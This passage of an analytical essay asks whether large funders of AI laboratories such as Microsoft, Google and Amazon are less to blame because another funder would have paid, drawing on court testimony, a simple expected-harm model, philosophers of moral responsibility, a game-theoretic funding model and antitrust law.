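Microsoft's terms gave it a say over OpenAI without day-to-day control. Nadella told the jury that the agreements gave Microsoft broad access to OpenAI's technology but no operational control (Redmond Channel Partner, *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI*, 2026). Microsoft could veto major decisions, including payments to partners and any dissolution. According to the FTC staff, Hoffman sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, and Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024.

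Microsoft had a veto because the partnership agreement required approval from investors holding a majority of the capital, and Microsoft had supplied 85% of it. A single substitute investing $1 billion would probably have had the same veto, unless OpenAI had negotiated a different agreement.

Google and Amazon later accepted non-voting shares in Anthropic, but this is weak evidence that either would have asked OpenAI for less than Microsoft did. Anthropic could play two large investors off against each other in 2023, and OpenAI apparently could not in 2019. Amazon's known demands of OpenAI, the marketing commitments that annoyed Altman in 2016, are also a poor guide to what it would have wanted for $1 billion, because they concerned a small computing deal.

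Microsoft accepted a term that was unusually generous to OpenAI. It would have lost access to later models if OpenAI's board had declared that the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a person at most mental tasks. A different funder might have refused this term. The companies have since agreed that an independent panel must make the declaration and that Microsoft keeps its rights until 2032 regardless.

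Musk's terms differed most from Microsoft's. He wanted a majority stake, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive, according to OpenAI, which has been fighting him in court. Altman testified that Musk was offering a lot of money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. If Musk had funded OpenAI instead, one person would have had power over it that Microsoft never had.

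The main complaint about Microsoft's influence is that it put pressure on OpenAI to earn money. OpenAI expanded its sales operation in response to the $100 million revenue target that Murati described, but its projected revenue for 2022 was under $30 million. If the two figures measure the same thing, OpenAI missed the target by about 70%, and Microsoft still invested $10 billion. The target changed how OpenAI behaved, but it was not a firm condition of the investment.

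Nadella's push for a paid version of ChatGPT made even less difference. Altman already hoped to have it ready by the end of January 2023, and said he was hurrying because OpenAI had run out of capacity. Legal issues delayed it, and the subscription went on sale on 1 February at $20 a month. Nadella's preference could have moved that date by a few weeks at most.

Former employees told Kahn that pressure to focus on language models grew after Microsoft's first investment, partly because those models had immediate commercial uses. Sutskever accepted that the partnership had created an expectation of useful products but denied that safety had suffered. An investor that hoped to profit from cloud sales or rising share prices would have created much the same expectation.

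Brockman argued that the Microsoft partnership had made OpenAI less commercial than it would otherwise have been, because Microsoft already had thousands of salespeople and OpenAI did not need to hire its own. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument has some force if the alternative funder was SoftBank or a venture fund. It has less if the alternative was Amazon or Google, which also had sales forces to offer.

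The funder's identity probably mattered most in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman. Helen Toner, a director who voted to remove him, testified that Microsoft's offer to hire the whole staff "changed the calculus" for the board. The offer made the employees' threats to leave more credible and gave Altman more leverage to return, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*. Google or Amazon could have made a similar offer. An investment fund had no laboratory or data centres for several hundred researchers, so if one had been the backer, the board might have prevailed or the company might have fallen apart.

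### What Microsoft would have done instead

If Microsoft had refused, it would still have had its money and chips, and it would have used them for something. The fair comparison is therefore between the actual deal and a world in which Microsoft says no and then does the next thing on its list. If *D* is the harm that this other use would have caused, the expected difference becomes

(1 − *p*) × *H* + *p* × *h* − *D*.

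Leaving out *D* makes the funder look more influential than it was, because it treats the resources as if they would have lain idle.

There is good evidence that funding OpenAI displaced other AI work at Microsoft. At trial, Nadella testified that the company could not build two supercomputers, one for OpenAI and one for itself, and had to divert scarce computing from its own AI teams, GeekWire reported. He called the decision a "one-way door". In early 2023 Microsoft rationed AI hardware among its internal teams to keep enough for products that used GPT-4, according to The Information. The Information also reported that start-ups were struggling to get chips while Microsoft and other cloud companies diverted supply to internal teams and bigger customers.

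The contract also barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI by itself and capped the size of the models it could train, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. The ban was to last until 2030, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Microsoft set up its own frontier team in November 2025, days after it and OpenAI restructured their partnership.

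Microsoft might well have built its own laboratory in 2019, as Gates wanted, but it is less likely that the laboratory would soon have been strong. Scott thought the company was several years behind, and even in 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's new team, expected to need several more years to fully reach the frontier. A Microsoft laboratory would probably have done much less harm than OpenAI, at least at first.

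Suppose, as a guess, that *D* is 0.2*H*. If *h* is 0.1*H* and the chance of a substitute is 47%, the 2019 figure, the expected difference falls from 0.58*H* to 0.38*H*. If the chance is 95%, it falls from about 0.15*H* to slightly below zero. In that case, if Microsoft had refused, OpenAI would have received nearly the same support from somebody else, and Microsoft would have entered the race as an additional competitor. So displacement helps the defence most where a substitute was already very likely.

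A substitute funder would also have had to divert resources from other uses. If Amazon had built OpenAI's supercomputer, it would have had fewer chips for its other customers and its own teams. This lowers the harm in the world where Microsoft refuses, which again raises Microsoft's expected difference, though nobody has tried to estimate by how much.

*D* was probably much smaller for Google, which kept running DeepMind at full scale while funding Anthropic. For Microsoft, *D* has shrunk since late 2025, because the company now owns a large stake in OpenAI and trains its own models. Suleyman called this arrangement "a best-of-both environment".

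### Whether someone worse would have filled the gap

A stronger version of the defence is that the substitute would have been less careful, so the actual funder reduced the harm. In the formula, *h* is then negative. If we ignore displacement, the expected difference is zero when the extra harm from a substitute equals (1 − *p*)/*p* times *H*.

This test is demanding for Microsoft in 2019. With *p* at 47%, a substitute would have had to do more than twice as much harm as Microsoft. In January 2023, with *p* at 85% for the money, 18% more harm would have been enough. For Google or Amazon alone in late 2023, with *p* at about 80%, it would have taken 25% more. The claim is much easier to believe where a substitute was nearly certain, because refusing would then have had little chance of preventing the harm altogether.

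There is little evidence that Microsoft was more careful than Amazon or Google would have been. All three are large cloud companies with similar commercial reasons to invest. Musk is the most plausible example of a worse funder because of the control he sought, but he said he wanted to guard against the dangers of AI, and OpenAI had already rejected him.

Laboratories make the claim more often than funders do. OpenAI's founders met in 2015 because they feared that Google, which had bought DeepMind, might monopolise AGI. Anthropic has the most developed version, a bet that it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. Its constitution for Claude adds that commercial success pays for safety research on the strongest models and gives the company influence over policy and industry norms. Google and Amazon could likewise say that they funded the careful laboratory.

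This reasoning has strengths. A company without frontier models can't study their dangers as directly, and customers who use Claude might otherwise have used a less careful rival's product. If the race would have been just as fast without Anthropic, adding a more careful participant improves it.

The main objection is that a new laboratory adds to the field as well as taking somebody's place in it. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all compete with one another. Musk left OpenAI saying that Google needed a proper competitor, and in 2023 he founded xAI to compete with OpenAI. Founders who distrusted the existing laboratories kept adding new ones. Anthropic's bet succeeds only if its good influence outweighs the extra competition it brings, and Anthropic is poorly placed to judge fairly how careless its rivals are.

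Competition can also make careful companies less careful. A former OpenAI employee told Kahn that the company dropped its limits on DALL-E 2, an image generator, as soon as rivals released similar products. OpenAI replied that it had widened access only after careful testing. Google's response to ChatGPT fits the same pattern. It also counts against OpenAI's founding argument, because in 2022 Google, the company OpenAI's founders had feared, was holding its chatbot back.

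## Whether making no difference removes blame

Even if another firm was able and willing to pay for a deal, and the harm would have been as bad and come as soon, the defence still needs its fourth premise, that the actual funder is therefore less to blame or not to blame at all. Business history can't establish that premise. Philosophers have mostly tested the idea on cases involving weapons, where "if we don't, someone else will" is an old answer to critics.

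### The argument for the defence

A defender can argue in three steps:

1. An act is wrong only if it makes things worse than they would otherwise have been.
2. The funding did not make things worse.
3. So the funding was not wrong.

If replaceability shows that the deal was not wrong, and nobody is to blame for an act that was not wrong, then the funder is not to blame. Replaceability is then a justification. A funder who admits that the deal was wrong but says it had no choice is offering an excuse, and needs a different argument.

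Step 1 comes from consequentialism, the view that an act is right if no alternative open to the agent would have had better results. Utilitarianism, the best-known version, measures results by happiness or well-being. People who reject consequentialism may still find the step plausible, because an act seems to hurt nobody if it leaves everyone as they would otherwise have been.

### Glover's weapons scientist

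The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation, Glover, 2003). He begins with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that his country would do better to drop the research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover notes that the same argument applies to hired killers and torturers, since somebody is always willing to do those jobs. Few people take the argument seriously in those cases, yet he thinks anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences will find it very hard to refute.

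He rejects the usual retort, "What if everyone did that?" Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that the description of "that" has to include every feature that affects the results. Here, that means asking what would happen if every qualified scientist took such a job whenever an equally good scientist would otherwise take it. Nothing would change, just as nothing changes when one scientist does it. A description that leaves out relevant features gives a different answer, and acting on it is sometimes disastrous. A country that asked only what would happen if everyone disarmed might disarm alone and be defenseless against its enemies.

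Glover finds side effects more promising. The scientist could instead do useful research that his rival for the job might never have done. If he refuses on principle, he may slightly lower the standing of weapons work among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job meaning to work slowly, he has to lie every day, and habits of deceit are hard to confine to one part of life. Small effects can also grow through what Glover calls spirals, as when each person who sells a currency makes others more anxious to sell.

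None of this is certain to defeat the argument. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job prospects might find that the side effects favour taking the work. In such cases Glover accepts the conclusion rather than a list of absolute prohibitions, because he sees no principle for deciding what belongs on the list. He adds, with some irony, that it may sometimes be better not to publish the conclusion. The worry, according to Pomona College's lecture notes on the essay (2021), is that people would use specious versions of the argument to rationalise terrible behaviour.

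The side effects of a funder's choice count under the third premise. If Microsoft's refusal would have made OpenAI less respectable to other investors, the result without Microsoft would not have been much the same. If the first three premises are true even when side effects are counted, Glover's position supports the defence.

He also dismisses an appeal to fairness. Someone who stops helping to push a car makes the others push harder, but someone who doesn't vote puts no extra burden on other voters. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019) objects that it can be unfair not to do one's part even when nobody else bears a cost. This objection matters where others are holding back, as under an arms embargo, because a country that sells anyway takes advantage of the rest. It matters less for AI in 2019, when companies had no agreement to hold back.

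### George the chemist

Bernard Williams attacked utilitarian reasoning about such cases two years before Glover's essay, in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). His example is George, an unemployed chemist in poor health with small children, whose wife's work is straining the family. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such research, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man without scruples who will probably push the work along faster.

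A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, since his family would gain and weapons research would go more slowly. Williams disagrees. He argues that George has built his life around commitments that include his opposition to these weapons, and that he can't treat that opposition as just another preference, to drop whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best results. Williams calls demanding this of him "an attack on his integrity".

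A utilitarian might reply by counting George's distress at doing the work as one more bad result. Williams anticipated this reply and argued that, by utilitarian standards, it is irrational to feel bad about an act that had the best results, so a consistent utilitarian should give the feeling little or no weight.

Glover answers Williams differently, by denying that a person loses his integrity when he overrules a moral feeling. Someone may feel revulsion at experiments on animals, think about what medicine gains from them, and decide that the revulsion was exaggerated. Feelings are also poor guides to what a person believes. An atheist brought up to go to church may still feel guilty about lying in bed on Sunday.

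Williams's argument protects only people who object to the work, and that limit matters more here than Glover's objections. The zealous rival has no commitment to betray, so integrity gives him no reason to refuse. An investor who welcomes the technology is in the same position. George's case is also closer to Anthropic's argument for building frontier models than to the replaceability defence, because George would do less harm than the man who would replace him.

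### A second assassin in waiting

Suppose an assassin shoots a man for money, and a second assassin would have killed the man a moment later anyway. This is a case of preemption, in which one agent brings about a result that another stood ready to bring about. Hardly anyone would conclude that the first assassin did nothing wrong, so step 1 of the argument looks false. Clearing him would also have the strange result that nobody is guilty of the murder, since the second assassin never fired.

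Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* discusses a similar example that the philosopher Victor Tadros adapted from Williams. In the original, soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain offers to free nineteen if a traveller called Jim shoots one himself. In Tadros's version there is only one villager, whom a soldier will kill if Jim doesn't, and Jim's reward for doing it is some jellybeans that would otherwise go to waste. Tadros thinks Jim would surely act wrongly by killing the villager.

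Christensen points out that many people who reject consequentialism would let Jim shoot in the original case, but not if he had to shoot someone from another village whom the soldiers meant to leave alone. So it matters to them that the victim would die anyway. But it matters there because Jim also has a very good reason to shoot: he would save nineteen people. In the version where he gains only jellybeans, he has no such reason, and the fact that the victim would die anyway does not give him one.

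A consequentialist can reply that these cases only reveal bad character. A man who will kill for money or sweets usually does great harm, so it is useful to condemn people like him, and the habit of condemning them carries over to the rare case in which the killing changes nothing. This explains some of the reaction, but not all. The second assassin has the same character as the first and was ready to kill for the same fee. Someone who thinks only luck separates them may call them equally bad people, but only the first has killed anybody.

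But preemption does not show that every replaceable contribution to harm is wrong. The assassin aims at the death and causes it himself. Christensen observes that many arms exporters foresee that buyers may hurt innocent people but do not aim at this. The exporter would still profit if rebels blew up the weapons on delivery. A defender can therefore give up step 1 as a general rule and keep a narrower one, which the assassin cases do not contradict. Under the narrower rule, supplying something for others to misuse is wrong only if it makes things worse.

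### What the agent did and what came about

The narrower rule conflicts with the idea that people are responsible for their own acts in a way that they are not responsible for other people's. Williams argues that consequentialists cannot accept this idea. If only outcomes matter, a person is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, a doctrine Williams calls negative responsibility. If Jim refuses the captain's offer, twenty people die instead of one, but the soldier Pedro kills them for his own reasons, and Jim does not make him do it.

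On this view, the claim that someone else would have paid concerns only the outcome, and the actual funder is still responsible for having funded the laboratory. Had it refused, the substitute would have been responsible instead. Glover discusses a closely related view, which he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle after the novelist's Nobel lecture. Solzhenitsyn said that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him.

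Glover objects that the person who refuses keeps his hands clean while other people usually suffer for it. He imagines a traveller in Jim's position who explains that he read an interesting article by Bernard Williams and so must preserve his integrity, even though nineteen people he could have saved will die. Glover also thinks the principle depends on a doubtful distinction between causing harm and deliberately allowing it.

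The clean-hands objection is strong against Jim and has some force against George, whose refusal would speed up the weapons' development. It is much weaker when the replacement is exact, because a funder with a perfect substitute does not make the victims worse off by refusing. The funder gives up only its own profit, which the substitute then earns.

But why should anyone have to refuse when refusing would help nobody? Christensen sketches one answer without developing it. The arms seller treats other people's misfortune as an opportunity for gain, and part of their misfortune is that so many suppliers are willing to arm their oppressors. A funeral director also earns money from misfortune, but by easing it. The reason to refuse is therefore to avoid profiting from a contribution to someone's injury, whether or not refusing prevents the injury. Similarly, it seems wrong to buy a stolen bicycle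 even when another buyer is waiting.

This is a plausible reason, but it is strongest when the product is mainly useful for hurting people and the seller's only motive is money. It is weaker when the harm is an uncertain side effect of something useful. Williams did not turn his distinction into a strict rule, since he thought the utilitarian was wrong about George but probably right about Jim.

### Frankfurt's unused backup

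People often try to avoid blame by saying that they had no choice. This excuse relies on the principle that people are morally responsible for an act only if they were able to avoid it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities*, 2020). Frankfurt argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) that the principle is false.

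In Frankfurt's main example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. If Jones is about to choose something else, Black will make him do it by a threat, a potion or direct control of his brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided the action, but Frankfurt thinks he is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black's readiness played no part in leading him to act. Frankfurt proposes replacing the principle with the claim that a person is not responsible if he acted *only because* he could not have done otherwise.

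Like Black, a substitute funder is an unused backup. But Black would have made Jones himself act, so Jones had no alternative. Amazon would have invested its own money, leaving Microsoft free to say no, as it did when OpenAI wanted more support in early 2018. If the first three premises are true, Microsoft could not have prevented the harm, but it could have avoided contributing to it.

This difference makes replaceability a worse excuse than Jones's. Some philosophers defend the original principle by arguing that Jones still had a small alternative, the "flicker of freedom" that *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes. He could at least have failed to give the sign that would have prompted Black to intervene. The funder had the ordinary option of refusing, so even someone who thinks Frankfurt was wrong can hold it responsible for its act.

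If a defender restates the principle to say that nobody is responsible for an outcome he could not have prevented, then the first assassin is not responsible for his victim's death, which few people will accept.

Frankfurt's argument works against replaceability as an excuse but not as a justification. His cases concern whether an agent is responsible for an act, and he says that Jones would keep his claim to praise as well as his liability to blame. A consequentialist can therefore agree that Microsoft was fully responsible for investing in OpenAI and still insist that investing was not wrong.

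### Kutz and taking part

The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that a person is accountable for what a group does if he intentionally takes part in it, even if his own part makes no difference. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that any one airman could say the city would have burned without him. Kutz holds each airman accountable for the destruction anyway, because each set out to do his share of it.

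Kutz requires a participant to intend to contribute to something the group does together, not just to know that harm will follow. A shopkeeper who suspects what a customer will do with a knife has not joined the customer's plan, and Kutz treats such suppliers as a harder case.

Kutz's critics can again say that this only shows something bad about the airman's attitude, since Kutz locates the fault in what the airman was willing to join. They can also ask why an airman should refuse to fly if the city will burn anyway. Kutz's best answer relies on his view that accountability is a relation between particular people. A survivor has a reason to resent the men who flew that doesn't apply to someone who stayed at home, and the airman can't remove that reason by pointing to the size of the fleet. This is convincing about how the survivor may regard him afterwards, but it is less clear that it gives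 him a decisive reason to refuse beforehand, particularly if he would lose a great deal by refusing.

### Deciding beforehand and judging afterwards

Whether a company may fund an AI lab and whether it is to blame for having done so are different questions, and the defence can succeed on one but fail on the other. Williams remarks that utilitarians care mostly about the first question, the one asked before acting. J. J. C. Smart, his co-author and opponent, regarded praise and blame as acts that people should judge by their effects. On Smart's view, blaming a funder for a deal that was not wrong could be useful if it discouraged others from making worse ones. Williams objects that blame used this way works only if its targets don't know its purpose, because people respond badly to blame they think is unfair.

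Christensen separates two ways of using the "no difference" argument. A seller who uses it retrospectively says that the sale in fact made no difference. One who uses it prospectively says that he had good reason to expect that it would make none. He gives two cases in which these come apart from good conduct:

- An exporter sees strong evidence that no other supplier is offering the same weapons on the same terms, and sells them anyway. It later turns out that others were offering them.
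- An official approves a sale that makes no difference, and the evidence would have told him so, but he never looked at it.

Each seller was lucky that his sale did no harm. Christensen thinks the exporter acted impermissibly given the evidence, and that the official also seems to have acted wrongly, because anyone who arms an oppressive government should start by assuming that the weapons will make a difference. It is hard to see why luck should free either man of blame, though it may matter to a consequentialist who looks only at actual results.

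Christensen also distinguishes a conditional exporter, who sells only when he expects the sale to make no difference, from an unconditional exporter, who sells regardless. Only the conditional exporter is guided by the reason he gives. This fits Frankfurt's point that a circumstance that did not lead someone to act should not affect how we judge him. It suggests testing the defence by asking whoever offers it whether they would have refused if no one else had been willing.

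Before a deal, replaceability can count in favour of going ahead if the funder has investigated it and has good evidence for it. Afterwards, it helps the funder's case only if the funder believed at the time that it was replaceable and would otherwise have acted differently. If the funder had good evidence that a substitute was ready but none was, it may not be to blame for the harm its investment did.

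### Tear gas for Hong Kong and $1 billion for OpenAI

In September 2014 the Hong Kong police fired tear gas at peaceful pro-democracy protesters. A British company had supplied the gas with the British government's approval. Philip Hammond, then foreign secretary, called this "a rather immaterial point" and said, "They could buy CS gas from the US." In July 2015 the government licensed a British company to sell Hong Kong unlimited quantities of tear gas and other crowd-control equipment.

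The table applies each view to such a sale and to Microsoft's 2019 investment, assuming in both cases that a substitute was ready on the same terms and that the harm was real.

| View | Tear gas for Hong Kong | Microsoft in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Only acts that make things worse are wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| Integrity (Williams on George) | A reason to refuse only for someone who opposes such sales | The same; Gates objected, but because he wanted Microsoft to build its own AI |
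| Preemption | Defeats the general rule, but Britain did not aim at the harm | The same |
| Answering for one's own act | Probably wrong | Unclear |
| Frankfurt | No excuse: Britain could refuse, and stopped issuing new licences in June 2019 | No excuse: Microsoft could refuse |
| Kutz | Weak case: Britain supplied the police but did not join their operation | Stronger case: Microsoft joined a common project |

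Britain's and Microsoft's own acts are judged differently because the two could foresee different things and supplied different things. After 2014 Britain knew how the Hong Kong police used tear gas, and the gas has few other uses for a police force. Microsoft paid for research that could serve many purposes, and any harm also depended on later decisions by OpenAI and its competitors. Microsoft profited from customers who wanted AI, so it is harder to say that it treated anyone's misfortune as an opportunity.

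Christensen would add a consequentialist complaint about Hong Kong. Protesters may reasonably take a sale as a sign that the seller doesn't care what happens to them. He counts their distress as a further harm, which he calls an expressed harm. He thinks such harms add up, whereas the physical harm from one country's gas may replace the harm from another's. If he is right, the British sale did make things worse, and the second step of the defender's argument fails. His view is easiest to accept when several countries sell at once. Microsoft's 2019 investment did not plainly insult any comparable group.

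On Kutz's account, the order is reversed and Microsoft is more to blame. Microsoft built OpenAI's supercomputer, licensed its technology and announced the partnership as a shared effort to develop advanced AI. If that work was wrongful, Microsoft took part in the wrong. If the wrong was a race among the laboratories, the case against Microsoft is weaker, because rivals trying to beat each other do not share a plan as the crews of a bomber fleet do.

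Microsoft also does badly on the test of whether it would have refused if no one else had been willing to fund OpenAI. Its executives gave Google's lead and future Azure revenue as their reasons for investing, and both would have applied if no one else had been ready to invest. Nadella told the court that he was proud of investing when nobody else was willing. If he believed that in 2019, he expected Microsoft's money to make a difference, and proof that Amazon had been waiting to invest would put Microsoft in the position of the lucky exporter. Microsoft could still say it had no reason to expect harm from the deal. But that defence does not depend on another funder being available, and the partners' promise to keep safety central suggests they knew there were risks.

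## When each funder points to the others

Suppose Google says Amazon would have funded Anthropic, Amazon says the same of Google, and Microsoft says either of them would have funded OpenAI. All three claims could be true. If each is also a complete defence, none of the three is to blame for what they brought about together.

Governments use this kind of argument too. In October 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, told MPs who wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia that Britain would be "vacating a space that would rapidly be filled by other Western countries" (Falk, Neuber and Szech, *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, 2019). A minister in one of those countries could have said the same about Britain.

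Each firm paid deliberately and could have refused, so it is hard to accept that a bad outcome here would have no culprit, as a defender might claim. The firms' separate effects also add up to less than their joint effect. On the earlier estimates for late 2023, Anthropic's chance of finding the money would have fallen by about 20 percentage points if either Google or Amazon had refused, and by 65 if both had. If each firm answers only for its own 20 points, nobody answers for the other 25.

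### Parfit's group argument

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed this problem in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his cases, X and Y shoot him at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. This is overdetermination, in which more agents act than the result requires. Neither gunman leaves Parfit worse off than he would otherwise have been, yet it would be absurd to say that neither acts wrongly. Parfit answers that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

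Parfit did use counterfactual reasoning in other cases. In one, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. I could be one of the four, or I could let a fifth person take my place and save ten other people on my own. If I count my share of the rescue, joining it looks better, because a quarter of a hundred is 25. Parfit thinks this is a mistake and that I should save the ten, since the miners will be saved either way. So he thinks being replaceable matters a great deal when someone is deciding where to do good.

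Parfit's best-known case involves a thousand torturers. Each presses a button that adds an imperceptible amount to the pain of each of a thousand victims, who end up in agony. He used the case to ask whether there can be imperceptible harms, as McMahan explains in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (2021). *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette, 1987) raises the same issue about people whom the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak may have harmed very slightly. The torturers case is a good reply to someone who says his contribution was too small to matter. Microsoft, Google and Amazon made very large contributions, so the case of the two gunmen is a closer comparison.

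### Which group counts

Parfit would have survived the shooting if X, Y and the dancer Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire had nothing to do with it. Parfit therefore limits the group to the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which here is X and Y.

The rule is harder to apply to the funders, because Anthropic alone could have prevented any harm from its models by not building them. If only the smallest group counts, its investors seem to be left out. A better reading counts any group that could together have prevented the harm, but could not have done so without every one of its members. Anthropic is one such group, and Google and Amazon together are another, provided that nobody else would have replaced them both.

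That proviso is a weakness, since there was about a 35% chance in late 2023 that someone else would have funded Anthropic. If Nvidia and some venture funds were ready to pay, then Google and Amazon could not have prevented the harm even together, and the group has to include firms that did nothing. Similarly, if Amazon was ready to fund OpenAI in 2019, Microsoft could not have prevented the harm alone. But it seems wrong to blame Amazon for an investment it didn't make, and it would be odd if Amazon's readiness cleared Microsoft. Parfit's argument works well when several funders paid, as with Anthropic, but badly when one paid and the others were only ready to.

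Parfit later gave up the argument. In *What We Together Do*, a very rough draft of March 1988, Parfit wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together. The draft defends judging each act by its own consequences. It begins by distinguishing objective from subjective rightness, which lets a consequentialist answer the gunmen case without appealing to groups. X can rarely be sure that Y will fire and hit, so X's shot carries a serious risk of making the difference. The same reply applies to Microsoft in 2019, when the chance of a comparable substitute was a little under half. It has little force when a firm is nearly certain that another will pay.

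### Later answers

Even if a group has done wrong, it may not follow that each member should have acted differently. In "Group Morality" (1987), the philosopher Frank Jackson describes drivers who are all going too fast, where anyone who slowed down alone would cause a crash. The drivers together ought to go slower, but each ought to keep up with the rest. A funder could claim to be in a similar position, but the cases differ because a driver who slows down alone makes things worse, while a funder that refuses alone usually only gives up a profit.

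Julia Nefsky also thinks that pointing to the group doesn't explain why an individual should refrain if refraining changes nothing. In "How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference" (2017), she argues that an act can help bring about a result without being decisive. It helps if it is part of what causes the result and if, at the time of the act, the result might still have failed to come about for lack of such acts. For example, a vote for a candidate who wins by thousands helped her win if the race was still open when the voter cast it.

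On this view, a firm has a reason to refuse as long as enough others might refuse too. Enough firms might still have refused to fund OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in 2023. By 2026, so many investors wanted shares in both laboratories that one more refusal to invest could hardly have helped keep money from them, though refusing to supply computing power might still have made a difference.

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees avoid choosing a group at all. In "An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility" (2012), they hold someone responsible for an outcome if three conditions are met:

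- He acted intentionally and on his own account.
- His act was a cause of the outcome.
- He had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing to it.

For the second condition they use a test from legal theory, under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Suppose that either Google's or Amazon's money would have been enough for Anthropic. Google's money was then sufficient together with Anthropic's staff, chips and other resources, and those resources would not have been sufficient without it. The same is true of Amazon's money, so both firms are causes. Microsoft passes the test for OpenAI in 2019, but Amazon does not, because it paid nothing.

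The third condition is that the firm could have avoided contributing, even if it couldn't have prevented the outcome. All three firms could have refused at a cost that companies of their size could bear. Each is therefore responsible for the harm, if there was any, and none can pass its responsibility to the others. This seems to me the best answer to the circle of excuses, because it doesn't depend on what other funders would have done. It leaves open how much blame each firm deserves.

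### How the defence can make itself true

Each funder's expectation that others will pay can also lead it to pay. Falk and colleagues compare the problem to bribery. Someone who wants an illegal permit has to find only one official who will take a bribe, and an honest official cannot convince his colleagues that he is honest. Any official who suspects that another will take the money may as well take it himself. Similarly, a laboratory that needs a large backer may need only one.

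Suppose three firms each decide whether to fund a laboratory without knowing what the others will choose. A firm that funds it earns 4. If anyone funds it, every firm loses 10, which represents how much the firm minds the harm.

| The firm's choice | Both others refuse | At least one other funds |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | −10 |
| Fund | −6 | −6 |

Let *q* be the chance that at least one of the others funds the laboratory. Refusing is worth −10*q* on average and funding is worth −6, so a firm does better by funding whenever *q* is above 0.6. If the other two decide independently, *q* exceeds 0.6 when each has more than a 37% chance of funding. With nine possible rivals, about 10% each would be enough.

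There are two stable outcomes. If all three expect refusals, they all refuse and each gets 0. If all three expect funding, they all fund and each gets −6, which is worse for all of them. In the second case, each firm can truthfully say that its own refusal would have changed nothing, but only because the others reasoned the same way. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2020), in *Morals in multi-unit markets*, call this kind of reasoning a "self-fulfilling cycle".

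The example assumes that each firm would rather the laboratory got no money than earn the 4. A firm that expects no harm, or doesn't care about it, will fund the laboratory whatever the others do. That makes the other firms' excuses true, but the firm can't use the excuse itself, since its rivals didn't affect its choice.

### What a norm, a refusal or a promise would change

A norm against funding could work by penalizing firms that fund, for example through lost reputation or staff resignations. If that penalty is 3, funding is worth −9. A firm then does better by funding only if each rival has more than a 68% chance of funding.

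If one of the three firms publicly refuses and the other two believe it, each of those two has only one rival left to worry about. Funding is then the better choice only if that rival's chance of funding exceeds 60%, up from 37% for each rival when there were two. The firm that refuses risks ending up at −10 if another firm goes ahead.

A joint commitment removes most of that risk. Each firm promises to refuse if the other two do, and when all three refuse, each gets 0. But exclusive deals make the promise harder to keep. Suppose a sole backer earns 12 and several backers share that sum. A firm that funds alone then gets 2, more than the 0 it gets from refusing, so each firm is tempted to break its promise. A norm that penalizes the lone funder by 3 would lower its payoff to −1 and make the promise stable again.

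The agreement can also fail if an outsider is likely enough to pay. With a 35% chance that someone else pays, joint refusal is worth −3.5 to each firm, which is still better than −6. If an outsider is certain to pay, joint refusal is worth −10, and the agreement fails. If the earlier estimates for Anthropic are right, Google and Amazon could therefore have achieved something by refusing together in 2023. By 2026 they could no longer have kept Anthropic from raising money, but they could probably have denied it most of the computing power it needed.

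### Whether rivals may agree not to fund

In the United States, a single company may generally choose whom it deals with, as the Supreme Court recognised in *United States v. Colgate* (1919). An agreement among competitors not to deal with someone carries much more legal risk. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts have treated some joint refusals to deal as illegal without weighing their effects. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers who had jointly stopped representing poor defendants until the government raised their fees.

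Good motives are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that competitive bidding among engineers would lead to unsafe buildings. Three cloud companies that agreed not to fund a laboratory would have a better case if they had nothing to gain from the agreement, but Google and Microsoft build competing models, and a court would take that into account.

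In the closest precedent, Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024, alleging that they had used their shareholdings in coal companies to reduce output. In August 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. European Union law also bans agreements that restrict competition, though it exempts some whose benefits outweigh the harm and reach consumers. The UK's competition regulator issued guidance in 2023 that gives firms more freedom to make agreements on climate change, but the guidance doesn't cover AI.

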